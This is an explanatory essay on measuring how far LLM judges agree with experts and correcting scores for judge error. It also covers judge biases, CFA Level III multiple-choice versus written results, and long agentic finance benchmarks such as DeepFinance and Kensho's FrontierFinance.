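The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers to which the judge and the expert give the same mark. Suppose experts mark 100 credit memos and pass 90 of them. Three judges then mark the same memos:

| Judge | Good memos passed, of 90 | Bad memos failed, of 10 | Raw agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
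| Lenient | 88 | 2 | 90% | 0.24 |
| Even-handed | 81 | 9 | 90% | 0.59 |

All three agree with the experts on 90 memos, but the judge that passes everything has not detected a single bad one. Cohen's κ corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Of 100 memos, the lenient judge passes 96 and the experts pass 90. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass a memo 0.96 × 0.90 = 86.4% of the time and both would fail it 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 86.8%. Observed agreement is 90%, so κ is (0.90 − 0.868) ÷ (1 − 0.868) = 0.24.

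κ has a weakness of its own, because it depends on the mix of answers. If the even-handed judge marked 50 good memos and 50 bad ones with the same accuracy, raw agreement would still be 90%, but κ would rise from 0.59 to 0.80. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, two annotators gave one quality exactly the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet κ was −0.11. They had rated almost everything 4 or 5, which left κ very little variation to work with.

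It is safer to report the share of good answers that the judge passes (its sensitivity) and the share of bad answers that it fails (its specificity). *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of the two. An equivalent measure is Youden's J, the sum of the two shares minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The three judges in the table score 0, 0.18 and 0.80. J doesn't depend on the mix of good and bad answers, but estimating it reliably takes enough bad ones. If a judge fails nine out of ten bad answers, its true specificity could be from about 60% to 98%, so a tester may have to add answers from weak models or plant errors in good memos.

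Luo and Gao report that Meta had used a set of judges for over a year before the first independent audit. The usual measures of each part had looked acceptable, but in the audit the system's J for spotting the agent's failures was −0.022, no better than chance. After several rounds of audits and repairs, J reached 0.55.

Marks on a 1-to-5 scale need a weighted κ, in which a two-point disagreement usually counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Correlation is another common choice, but it can be perfect even if the judge adds a point to every mark.

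Readers should also check whose agreement a figure describes. The κ values of 0.64 to 0.84 in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) measure how well three human professionals agreed with each other. The paper presents them as evidence that its judges can replicate expert audits of Chinese finance answers, but they don't show how often the judges were right.

### Length, order, family and citations

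A judge's mistakes may favour certain answers. The tester can look for a length bias by checking whether the gap between the judge's marks and the experts' differs between short and long answers. If a judge picks the better of two answers, the tester should run each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) did this in *No Free Labels* and counted the result as a tie if the judge changed its choice.

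Models also tend to pass too many of their own wrong answers. In BizFinBench, GPT-4o marked every model, including itself, and came first at describing financial data with a score of 98.84. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 98.62, so a very small bias could have decided the order. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this problem by using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and testing no other Claude model.

Current judges can also prefer an answer because it has citations, a weakness that matters for research reports. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) made pairs of answers with the same content and added source labels and citation marks to one answer in each pair, so the right verdict was always a tie. On 200 pairs of general-knowledge answers, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length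 alone did not explain the effect.

Telling the judges to ignore citations removed the bias, but they then began to call ties between answers of different quality. In 50 pairs based on FinQA, both answers gave the right number, but one left out a step, such as the figure to divide by. Human annotators agreed almost completely about which explanation was better, but stricter instructions made the judges more likely to call a tie. A two-step procedure worked better. One call to the model removed the citations and recorded what each answer argued and omitted, and a second call compared the records. The judges then chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time.

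A bank may well want page references in a credit memo. It could add a separate criterion for whether the cited page supports the figure, so that the judge doesn't reward a reference just for being there.

### Correcting the score

If the tester knows how often a judge is wrong in each direction, simple arithmetic can correct the score. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and it passes 62% of a model's answers. Call the judge's pass rate p, the share of good answers it passes g and the share of bad ones b. The true pass rate is

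θ = (p − b) ÷ (g − b) = (0.62 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60

If 60 of 100 answers are good, the judge passes 54 of the good answers and 8 of the 40 bad ones, or 62 in total.

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error almost cancel. If 20% of a model's answers were good, the judge would mark 34% as good, and if 90% were good, it would mark 83% as good. The judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, so a true gap of 70 points would appear as 49.

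The formula comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to correct for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to model judges. (They are not the Lee, Yun and colleagues who built FinAutoRubric.) They also dealt with the main practical difficulty, which is that the error rates are estimates. If the 20% came from 100 bad answers, the true figure could easily be 13% or 29%. The same observed pass rate of 62% can therefore imply quite different true rates:

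| | Judge passes 10% of bad answers | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes 85% of good answers** | 69% | 65% | 58% |
| **90%** | 65% | 60% | 53% |
| **95%** | 61% | 56% | 49% |

A standard error for the corrected score has to include all three sources of uncertainty:

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × g(1 − g)/m₁] ÷ (g − b)

Here n is the number of answers the judge marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers that the experts marked as a check. With 1,000 answers in the test and 100 of each kind in the check, the standard error is about 4 points and the 95% range is roughly 52% to 68%. With only 25 of each kind in the check, the range would widen to about 46% to 74%. A tester who ignored the judge's errors would report 59% to 65%.

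Having the judge mark more answers hardly narrows the margin of error. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would be about 7 points either way, because the experts' sample is small. The experts could get nearly the same margin without the judge by marking 200 of the model's answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right more than about 85% of the time before using it beats relying on the experts' marks alone. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, though strong ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

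The judge could still save a lot of work if its error rates were the same for every model a bank tests later. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why it is risky to assume this. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

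In finance, two models might each get 60% of memos right, but one writes more persuasively. The judge passes 90% of both models' good memos, but it passes 20% of the plain model's bad memos and 35% of the persuasive model's. It therefore scores the models at 62% and 68%. Correcting both scores with the plain model's error rates gives 60% and 69%, which widens the gap from 6 points to 9 even though the models are equally accurate.

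The tester should therefore have experts mark some answers from each model and compare the judge's J across models. If J is low for every model, correction isn't worth attempting. A judge that passes 70% of good answers and 40% of bad ones has a J of 0.3, so an error of one point in the observed pass rate becomes more than three points in the corrected one. Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, works better with weak judges. It starts from the experts' average mark on a sample and uses the judge's marks only to adjust that average, but it needs expert marks for every model.

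### Judging without a trusted answer

Krumdick and colleagues, mostly at the financial data company Kensho, studied what happens when the judge has no reliable answer to compare with. Finance professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 questions in 80 two-part conversations. In one conversation, the first question is how the accounting standard IFRS 16 treats short leases, and the second is how a particular telephone lease affects the accounts. Each question took about an hour to write and verify.

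Six models answered these questions and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Each of the 1,200 answers received three human marks, and the markers failed an answer if any part of it was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of answers on which the marks reached no clear verdict, which probably makes the judges look slightly better. Five of the models then acted as judges, with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with an expert's. These are the κ values for GPT-4o when it marked answers one at a time:

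| Reference | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o got only 68% of the finance questions right, and on the rest it was almost useless as a judge without an expert's answer. The other four judges showed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, marked better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o did without one.

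The judges did worse with a wrong reference than with no reference. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, κ across the five judges was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with one that people had altered to be wrong. Wrong references also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote reference answers for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the benchmark MT-Bench, and 15 of them were incorrect or badly reasoned. Experts don't have to write every reference themselves. Answers that GPT-4o wrote and people verified gave a κ of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for answers that experts wrote, and the margins of error overlap.

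Today's judges would answer more of BFF-Bench correctly, so the problem would affect fewer of its questions. But testers want questions hard enough to separate the best models, and a judge from the same generation will get many of them wrong. For example, a judge that can't calculate Marlow's coverage after the new loan has no basis for marking down the fluent memo. A rubric that contains the right value gives the judge the reference it lacks. In a 2026 Kensho experiment on longer tasks, access to the rubric raised the judge's correlation with expert grades from 0.20 to 0.63.

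### Agreement on finance answers

BizFinBench shows how much the task matters. Lu and colleagues had four judges mark answers by one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and correlated the marks with experts' scores:

| Judge | Describing financial data | Using financial tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Tool use is easier to judge than a description of a share's price history, because the judge mainly has to check whether the model picked the right tool and gave it the right inputs, while a description can go wrong in many ways. Lu and colleagues improved the results with IteraJudge, a method in which a model rewrites the answer to improve one quality at a time and the judge compares the original with the final version. It raised GPT-4o's correlation on descriptions to 0.57. But because a model writes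 the improved version, that version can contain the same mistakes the judge makes.

The tool-use correlations may be based on very few answers. All eight, including those for IteraJudge, are multiples of 1/60, as they would be if nine items were ranked without ties. With nine items, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.96.

Agrawal and colleagues found much better agreement between a language-model judge and a human expert on FinTradeBench, which asks about large US technology and other NASDAQ-listed companies. One question, for example, is whether a fall in NVIDIA's share price was a buying opportunity. The judge scored accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity from 1 to 5, with access to the company filings and market data available at the time in question. A financial expert then scored 48 of the answers blind. Of the 192 scores, 76.6% matched exactly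 and 96.9% were within a point, with a weighted κ of 0.88. The judge scored relevance about 0.31 points higher than the expert did.

The 48 answers formed 24 pairs. The expert preferred one answer in 15 of them, and the judge agreed every time. The expert called the other nine pairs ties, but the judge found a difference in seven of them, so small gaps in its scores mean little. Some answers were written without any data and others with exactly the right data, and such large differences in quality are easy to see. Only one expert reviewed the answers, so it is unknown how closely two experts would have agreed.

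*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for using language models as judges. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro applied yes-or-no criteria to reports that ten research products had written for real investors' questions. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, did the same for a sample of 4,052 verdicts. Two analysts agreed 81% of the time on average (κ 0.62), while a model and an analyst agreed 85% of the time (κ 0.69). When all three models agreed and all three analysts agreed, the two groups reached the same verdict in 98.7% of cases.

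The models were also unanimous on 569 verdicts that split the analysts. Luan and colleagues then kept only criteria that at least one report met and another failed, and on which the models agreed for all ten reports. That left 2,600 of the 14,450 criteria, all of which models had written. This filter probably removes many of the points on which good analysts would differ. The resulting test is useful because judges can mark it reliably, but it covers less of what makes a report good.

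Other studies also find that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, or better. In *ICBCBench* (2026), a judge ranked pairs of financial reports the same way as experts 72.9% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed among themselves, but the check used only 15 cases. *FinTrace* (2026) reports a weighted κ of 0.72 between judge and people on the quality of final answers, against 0.57 between two people. This comparison favours the judge because it uses the average of the human scores, which is steadier than either person's score. Luan and colleagues compared individuals with individuals, so their result doesn't have this problem.

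### When a bank can rely on the judge

The favourable results mostly come from tasks where the judge could check answers against something definite, such as a yes-or-no criterion, market data or the right choice of tool. The poor results come from finance and accounting questions that the judge could not answer and from free descriptions of data, so the two sets of results are compatible. None of these studies tests a judge on a lending decision like Marlow's, where two good bankers might disagree.

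Judges are also consistent. When Luan and colleagues ran the same marking three times, 91% of the verdicts were identical in every run, even though each prompt contained a long list of criteria. The figure was slightly lower for criteria about insight. This consistency is an advantage over tired human markers, but it also means that judges repeat their mistakes. If three lenders mark a memo, their mistakes partly cancel out, but a judge that overlooks missing loan payments will probably overlook them in thousands of memos. Using judges from different companies helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

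For the Marlow rubric, a bank could let a judge mark the criteria that have fixed values, such as payments of $25.6 million, and have lenders check a sample of those marks. Lenders should mark the recommendation themselves until the bank has enough of their marks to measure the judge's error rates on that criterion. The bank would have to repeat the check whenever it changes the judge, the prompt or the kind of loan, because each change can alter the error rates.

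## Comparing both formats on the CFA Level III exam

Researchers who want to compare multiple-choice and written scores usually have to build both tests themselves. Level III of the CFA exam comes close to providing these, because it tests one syllabus, mainly portfolio and private wealth management, in both formats. Levels I and II are entirely multiple-choice.

A model's two scores can differ because of the format, the difficulty of the questions, or who marks the answers. The written half is also less open-ended than its usual name, "essay", suggests. The 43 essay questions that Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues used in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* are worth 149 points, or about 3.5 each, and come with reference answers and marking schemes. They are much closer to asking why Marlow's coverage ratio fell than to asking for a credit memo.

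### From failing to passing

The first studies left out the written half of the exam. In *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 mock exams for Levels I and II. They concluded that ChatGPT would probably fail both, while GPT-4 had a decent chance of passing them if the prompt included solved examples or asked it to reason.

In 2024, Mahfouz, Callanan and colleagues extended earlier CFA tests of language models to Level III. GPT-4o scored 63.4% on the multiple-choice questions and 46.2% on the written ones, and ChatGPT scored 44.2% and 17.4%. The usual correction for guessing among three options lowers the multiple-choice scores to 45.1% for GPT-4o and 16.3% for ChatGPT, each about a point below the written score. Guessing alone could therefore account for the whole difference, which doesn't necessarily show that the models recognise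 good answers better than they write them. The close match is probably partly a coincidence, since the questions differ and written answers can earn partial credit.

The most recent results on both halves come from *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, which Patel, Chen and colleagues published in December 2025. They used three Level III mock exams with 132 questions of each kind, and had OpenAI's o4-mini mark the written answers. These are the scores when the models reasoned step by step:

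| Model | Options | Options, corrected for guessing | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 52.3% | 28.4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 75.0% | 62.5% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.2% | 61.4% | 79.0% |
| Grok 4 | 78.0% | 67.0% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 81.8% | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 80.3% | 70.5% | 92.0% |

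(One passage of the paper attributes the Gemini scores to Level II, but they belong to Level III.)

After the correction, every model except DeepSeek-V3.1 did better on the written half. In medicine and atmospheric science, by contrast, scores fell sharply when researchers removed the answer options from questions. The higher written scores are weak evidence that models write about finance better than they choose answers, because an essay with one of its two points right earns half marks while a wrong multiple-choice answer earns nothing, and o4-mini may grade leniently.

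GPT-4o's written score rose by 20 points between the two studies, which Patel and colleagues put down to newer mock exams and a later version of the model. ChatGPT's written score rose even more, by 27 points, and its multiple-choice score rose by 8, although the version they tested dated from January 2024. An old model's writing doesn't improve on its own, so most of both rises probably came from the questions or the marking. Comparing Gemini 3.0 Pro's 92.0% with the 46.2% from 2024 therefore overstates the progress. The fair comparison is with GPT-4o's 66.7% on the same questions with the same marker, which still shows a large gain.

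All the models in the table are at least a year old. Since their release, test builders have mostly used multiple-choice CFA-style questions. Stanishevskii and colleagues have 318 questions in the style of Level III, and *The CLEF-2026 FinMMEval Lab* (Xie et al., 2026) uses 600 from across the CFA syllabus alongside exam questions in other languages. Both tests are entirely multiple-choice. No study published in 2026 appears to have tested newer models on both formats.

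### Do only the essays separate the best models?

Shetty and colleagues tested 23 models in 2025 on 60 multiple-choice questions and the 43 essays. The leading models scored between 71.7% and 76.7% on the multiple-choice questions, but their essay scores varied much more. The researchers concluded that top models perform similarly on multiple-choice questions and that essays better show how they differ.

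On 60 questions, a score of 71.7% is 43 right answers and 76.7% is 46. With so few questions, a model that is really 5 percentage points better than another could easily tie with it or score lower. A 5-point difference would be statistically significant only if each model answered roughly 580 questions, or fewer if both answered the same ones.

The test's short length only partly explains why the scores are so close. If ten equally good models answered 60 questions independently, their scores would typically span about ten questions, but these scores span only three. The models must have got mostly the same questions right and the same ones wrong. Selection also narrows the range, because the published list shows only the leading models and each model's best result from several prompts. Some questions may also be too hard for all of the models or have a wrong answer in the key.

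Other studies have found similar signs. Dai and colleagues report that all their general-purpose models had identical scores on whole topics of their CFA questions, such as 79.66% on financial statement analysis, and suggest that the models may share a performance ceiling. In the exams that Patel and colleagues used, the six reasoning models got 41 of their 72 answers on performance measurement wrong (57%), compared with 67% expected from random guessing. GPT-5 got 9 of the 12 questions wrong, while GPT-4, a model from 2023, got only 4 wrong. When a much weaker model does better on a topic, the tester should check the answer key for that topic before drawing conclusions about the models.

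Scores are much less bunched with 132 questions than with 60. The six reasoning models in the table above answered between 98 and 114 correctly, a spread of 12 percentage points, compared with 20 on the written half. The 6-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro is still only about 1.3 times its standard error. Patel and colleagues treat it as a trade-off between generations, but luck is a simpler explanation. The margins beside the models' scores measure variation between runs, so they don't help to rule out luck. Gemini 3.0 Pro's margin of zero on the multiple-choice questions shows only that it scored the same on every run.

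Essays separate broad groups of models better than multiple-choice questions do. In the 23-model study, reasoning models beat ordinary ones by 13.5 points on human-marked essays, compared with 3.7 points on multiple-choice questions, or 5.6 after correction for guessing. But essays are much less useful for ranking the top models. Seven models scored within about 7 points of each other under human marking. The essay half has 43 questions based on 11 cases, so its error is probably at least as large as that of the multiple-choice half.

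Law offers a comparison with far more questions. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXam*, collected 340 exams from the University of Zurich and made 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice ones from them. Three model judges marked each open answer and the lowest mark counted. Five of the models compare like this:

| Model | Four options | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 70.2 |
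| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4% | 57.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.5% | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.0% | 42.6 |

The models rank in the same order in both formats, and the multiple-choice questions separate the best models quite clearly. Fan and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.3 points or less on these questions. The true errors are probably somewhat larger, since the researchers generated the 4,696 questions from only 761 original ones. Still, the result is evidence that multiple-choice questions can tell strong models apart when there are enough hard ones.

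CFA question writers could borrow a method from *LEXam* that makes multiple-choice questions harder. Each question lists up to five legal statements, and each option names a different set of them as correct. With four options, a model that is sure about one or two statements can often eliminate the wrong options. With 32 options, every possible combination is listed, so the model has to judge all five statements correctly. On 385 such questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 68.6% with four options to 35.6% with 32. Most of the drop remains after correcting for guessing, with scores of 58% and 34%.

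### One set of essays and two markers

Shetty and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and a person with CFA Level III credentials each mark all 989 essay answers from 23 models (43 per model). The person's marks averaged 68.4%, which was 5.6 points higher than GPT-4.1's average of 62.8%. The two gave the same mark to about 70% of the answers.

If the person had simply added 5.6 points to every model, nobody choosing between models would need to care. The difference varied a great deal, however, and changed the order at the top:

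| Model | Person's mark | GPT-4.1's mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% (1st) | 75.2% (4th) | +8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 81.9% (2nd) | 76.5% (3rd) | +5.4 |
| o4-mini | 79.9% (3rd) | 83.2% (1st) | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% (4th) | 81.2% (2nd) | −2.7 |
| Grok 3 | 77.9% (joint 5th) | 73.2% (5th) | +4.7 |

GPT-4.1 ranked o4-mini first, while the human grader ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. The human grader gave Gemini 124 of the 149 points, and GPT-4.1 gave it 112. The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.91 across all 23 models, so either grader is good enough to screen out weak models, but the correlation is only about 0.68 among the ten models that the human grader rated highest.

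GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, gave its own essays 54.4%, while the human grader gave them 68.5%. This was the largest gap for any model, so there is no sign of the usual tendency of judges to favour their own work. Shetty and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the judge generally gave lower marks than the human grader. Their prompt told it to be strict and to give no partial credit beyond what the marking scheme allowed, and the reference answers were usually shorter than the models' answers. Neither reason explains why the judge gave o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash higher marks than the human grader did.

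Only one person marked the essays, so the study can't show how much two qualified markers would have differed. In the law study by Fan and colleagues, three legal experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 10, and two experts differed by almost 2 points on average, with a weighted κ of only 0.49. Fan and colleagues then compared their panel of model judges with each expert in turn, and the panel was closer to the average of the other two experts in 107 of 150 comparisons. If CFA markers disagree as much as these legal experts, some of the 8-point gap between Gemini's two marks could come from one marker's personal judgment.

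### Prompts, length and mock papers

Several other things change along with the format, and each can move the comparison by as much as the format does. The prompt is the easiest to see. Shetty and colleagues report these averages across their models, with GPT-4.1 marking the essays:

| Prompt | Options | Essays | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 61.8% | 57.4% | 4 |
| Plan a method of reasoning first, then follow it | 68.6% | 46.3% | 22 |
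| Reason step by step, three attempts | 69.1% | 60.4% | 9 |
| Reason step by step, five attempts | 69.6% | 61.0% | 9 |

Prompting the models to plan before answering raised their multiple-choice scores but badly hurt their essay scores, perhaps because the marking scheme rewards short, exact answers. A researcher who tried only that prompt would conclude that models are very bad at essays, even though they do about equally well on both formats when asked for direct answers.

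The headline results avoid this problem by using each model's best prompt for each half of the exam. However, the overall score of 79.1% for o4-mini averages a multiple-choice score from the planning prompt and an essay score from the step-by-step prompt, so no single prompt produced it. Choosing the best of several results on the same questions also tends to inflate every model's score.

A more worrying fault is that the models may have had the reference answers when choosing which step-by-step essays to submit. Each model wrote three or five versions, marked each out of ten, and submitted the one it rated highest. The prompt for this marking, as printed in the paper, includes the reference answer. If the researchers used it in that form, the models had information that no exam candidate has. For multiple-choice questions, the models took a majority vote among their attempts, without the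 reference answer. The advantage may not be large, since step-by-step essays beat direct ones by only 3 or 4 points on average, but all 989 essays in the marking experiment were selected this way.

Longer answers may also raise written scores. When Patel and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score rose from 86.6% to 92.0% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 73.4% to 79.0%, while their multiple-choice scores fell slightly. The prompt asked the models to include their reasoning in the reply, so the marker, o4-mini, saw longer answers. The researchers warn that judges tend to favour long answers, which may explain some of the gain. Their marking prompt was also more lenient than the strict one for GPT-4.1, because it listed reasoning quality and clarity of communication alongside accuracy. Nobody checked o4-mini's marks against a person's, so the 92.0% is less certain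 than the scores of the 23 models.

The law exams are another reason for caution. Gemini 3.0 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9 points on the CFA written answers, but on the *LEXam* open questions a preview version of Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 55.4, compared with 67.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may be better at finance and worse at law. It may also write in a way that suits one grader and not the other.

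All the Level III essays in these studies come from AnalystPrep, an exam preparation company, because CFA Institute does not publish its recent questions. The institute does sell mock exams, and Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,560 multiple-choice questions from them for *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, but their Level III set has no essays. Mock exams from preparation companies may have simpler cases and more obvious wrong options than the real exam, and their marking schemes may be easier for a model judge to apply, but nobody has published a comparison.

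### What a pass is worth

CFA Institute does not publish its pass mark, which varies with the difficulty of the exam. Researchers use estimates from candidates' websites and online forums, and the choice of estimate can decide whether a model with a borderline score passes. The 23-model study gives the Level III pass mark as both 63% and 65%, and Palmyra-Fin, a finance model that scored 63.4%, passes only at the lower mark. In the exams that Patel and colleagues used, GPT-4 averaged 62.0% over the two halves and failed by one point. Yao and colleagues apply the estimated Level II rule to their Level III questions, so a model could pass without writing any open-ended answers.

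A model can also pass with a serious weakness. The estimated passing rule for Level II is 60% overall and at least 50% in each topic. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both passed, although each got 11 of the 24 ethics questions wrong. One of GPT-5's ethics errors concerned an analyst and his supervisor who built a portfolio model for their own use, offered it to their employer, and sold it elsewhere after the employer declined. According to the answer key, they broke no rule. GPT-5 concluded that both had, because they accepted the money without first getting written consent. A compliance officer might prefer this overly strict error to an overly lenient one, but the exam scores both the same.

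CFA Institute's *Where AI Ends and Investment Judgment Begins* (2026), published on its blog in February, accepts that AI can pass all three levels but finds the research less clear about what this means for professional investors. In October, the same blog published a more direct argument by Michinori Kanokogi, a CFA charterholder. Kanokogi's *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?* (2026) describes the syllabus as the profession's continuing attempt to write down what its members need to know. The institute surveys practitioners about their work and updates the syllabus to match. Citing results from Patel and colleagues, Kanokogi argues that AI has now mastered whatever the profession has written down, and adds: "The critical part is what we have not written down." Kanokogi writes that passing the exams provided a foundation, and that judgement came later, from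 painful mistakes in the market and work with good investors.

The first half of this argument is slightly overstated. Although the ethics rules are written down in detail, some of the models that passed got nearly half of the Level II questions about them wrong. The models of late 2025 also missed 14% to 26% of the Level III options. Newer models have probably closed some of that gap, but the cited results don't show mastery at Level III.

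The second half is stronger, and the written exam answers don't refute it. Level III candidates have to apply what they know to a client's circumstances, which takes judgement, but each question specifies what to decide, supplies the relevant facts in a case of a few paragraphs, and has a marking scheme written in advance. Kanokogi gives examples of a different kind of judgement, such as noticing that two assumptions in an analysis are inconsistent or knowing which of a management team's claims to doubt. If an exam question identified the doubtful claim, candidates wouldn't have to find it themselves, which is the hard part.

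An author on the CFA Institute's blog has an obvious reason to say that human analysts still matter, and Kanokogi's account of learning judgement is one person's experience. But the institute doesn't consider passing the exams sufficient for human candidates either. Those who pass all three levels still need a bachelor's degree and three years of professional experience to qualify.

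## Testing whole pieces of financial work

A tester who wants to know whether a model can spot a doubtful claim on its own has to give it a whole job, with many documents and a short request. Several groups published such tests in 2026. The longest tasks take a person most of a working week, and the model works on them as an agent.

### Setting the job

For the Marlow loan, the tester would first fill a folder, which bankers call a data room, with documents. These might include three years of accounts, the loan contract and a later amendment, the owner's forecast, and emails in which the finance director and the sales manager disagree about orders. The request should be as brief as a real one, such as "Should we lend Marlow another $20 million, and on what terms?" The agent gets a spreadsheet program, a way to run code and perhaps a database of company filings. It hands in a spreadsheet and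 a memo, and markers score both with a rubric. Bankers who have never seen the task then do the same job, so the tester can learn how long it takes and what score a competent person gets.

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark of 21 tasks from investment banking and private equity (funds that buy whole companies). The tasks take a professional 27.1 hours on average. In one of them, a buyer is negotiating for a company called Corliss. The seller wants $50.5 million at completion and another $3 million later if two new parts go into production. The model has to say what price to put to the buyer's investment committee, which meets that afternoon. The data room has 18 files, including ledgers, emails, a chat log and a colleague's unfinished spreadsheet.

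The agent first has to work out what Corliss really earned, then decide whether to count the two new parts towards future earnings. The buyer's pricing rules set an 80% threshold for the chance that both parts succeed. Both need the same approval, which is 95% likely, and each then needs its own field trial, which is 90% likely. The chance that both succeed is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 77%, so the agent should exclude them. Another document lets the buyer choose the completion date. Waiting until 1 April lowers the price that satisfies one group of shareholders from $52.06 million to $50.80 million. The experts' answer is to offer $50.80 million in cash with no later payment.

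A marker can check both of these judgements because they follow from documents in the folder. Kanokogi's investors learned a kind of judgement that can't be settled from documents, and even a 27-hour task tests little of it.

### Kensho's FrontierFinance

Two unrelated benchmarks have the name FrontierFinance. The one with 11,543 criteria, which earlier sections described, comes from Samaya AI and dates from August 2026. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, at Kensho and S&P Global, had published the other in April. (Krumdick also led the Kensho study of judges on BFF-Bench.)

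The Kensho benchmark has 25 tasks, and in each the agent builds a financial model in a spreadsheet from scratch. There are five tasks of each of five types:

- a three-statement model forecasts a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow together;
- a discounted cash flow (DCF) model values a company from its future cash;
- a merger model combines two companies;
- a leveraged buyout (LBO) model tests whether a takeover funded largely with debt would pay off;
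- a lender model tests whether a borrower can repay, which is the closest to Marlow.

One LBO task concerns the games company Electronic Arts. The agent has to assume an offer of $210 a share and $18 billion of new debt, collect the accounts from official filings, forecast five years, calculate the investors' return and write a presentation for an investment committee. The instructions run to several pages and specify details as small as the font colours. They give the agent far more guidance than the Corliss request does, so the Kensho tasks mainly test whether the agent can build a financial model properly.

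Each rubric starts with a gating condition that sets the mark to zero if the agent used the wrong filings or financial year, to avoid spending hours marking a financial model that nobody could use. The rubric then takes off more points for mistakes that would take a person longer to fix.

Finance professionals with two to five years' experience did ten of the tasks, two of each type. They needed 18.3 hours on average, against an estimate of 12.5. People then marked their work and that of two agents:

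| Task | Type | Experts | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Experts' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Splunk | Merger | 77.5% | 69.9% | 72.9% | 20 |
| Johnson & Johnson and Shockwave | Merger | 73.0% | 80.6% | 75.6% | 17 |
| Merck | Three-statement | 67.6% | 73.8% | 36.5% | 35 |
| Rackspace | Three-statement | 77.4% | 49.2% | 67.6% | 35 |
| Electronic Arts | LBO | 72.2% | 77.1% | 76.1% | 19 |
| Walgreens | LBO | 74.4% | 61.6% | 35.3% | 21 |
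| Carnival | Lender | 79.8% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 7.5 |
| MGM | Lender | 76.0% | 71.6% | 62.5% | 6.5 |
| AutoZone | DCF | 88.6% | 78.7% | 58.7% | 11 |
| Thor | DCF | 85.0% | 70.5% | 61.1% | 11 |
| **Average** | | **77.2%** | **70.9%** | **61.8%** | **18.3** |

The experts beat GPT-5.4 on seven of the ten tasks. Their average lead was 6.3 points, with a 95% range of about −2 to 14, so ten tasks aren't enough to show that they were better. Their lead over Opus 4.6 was much clearer, at 15.4 points with a range of about 5 to 26.

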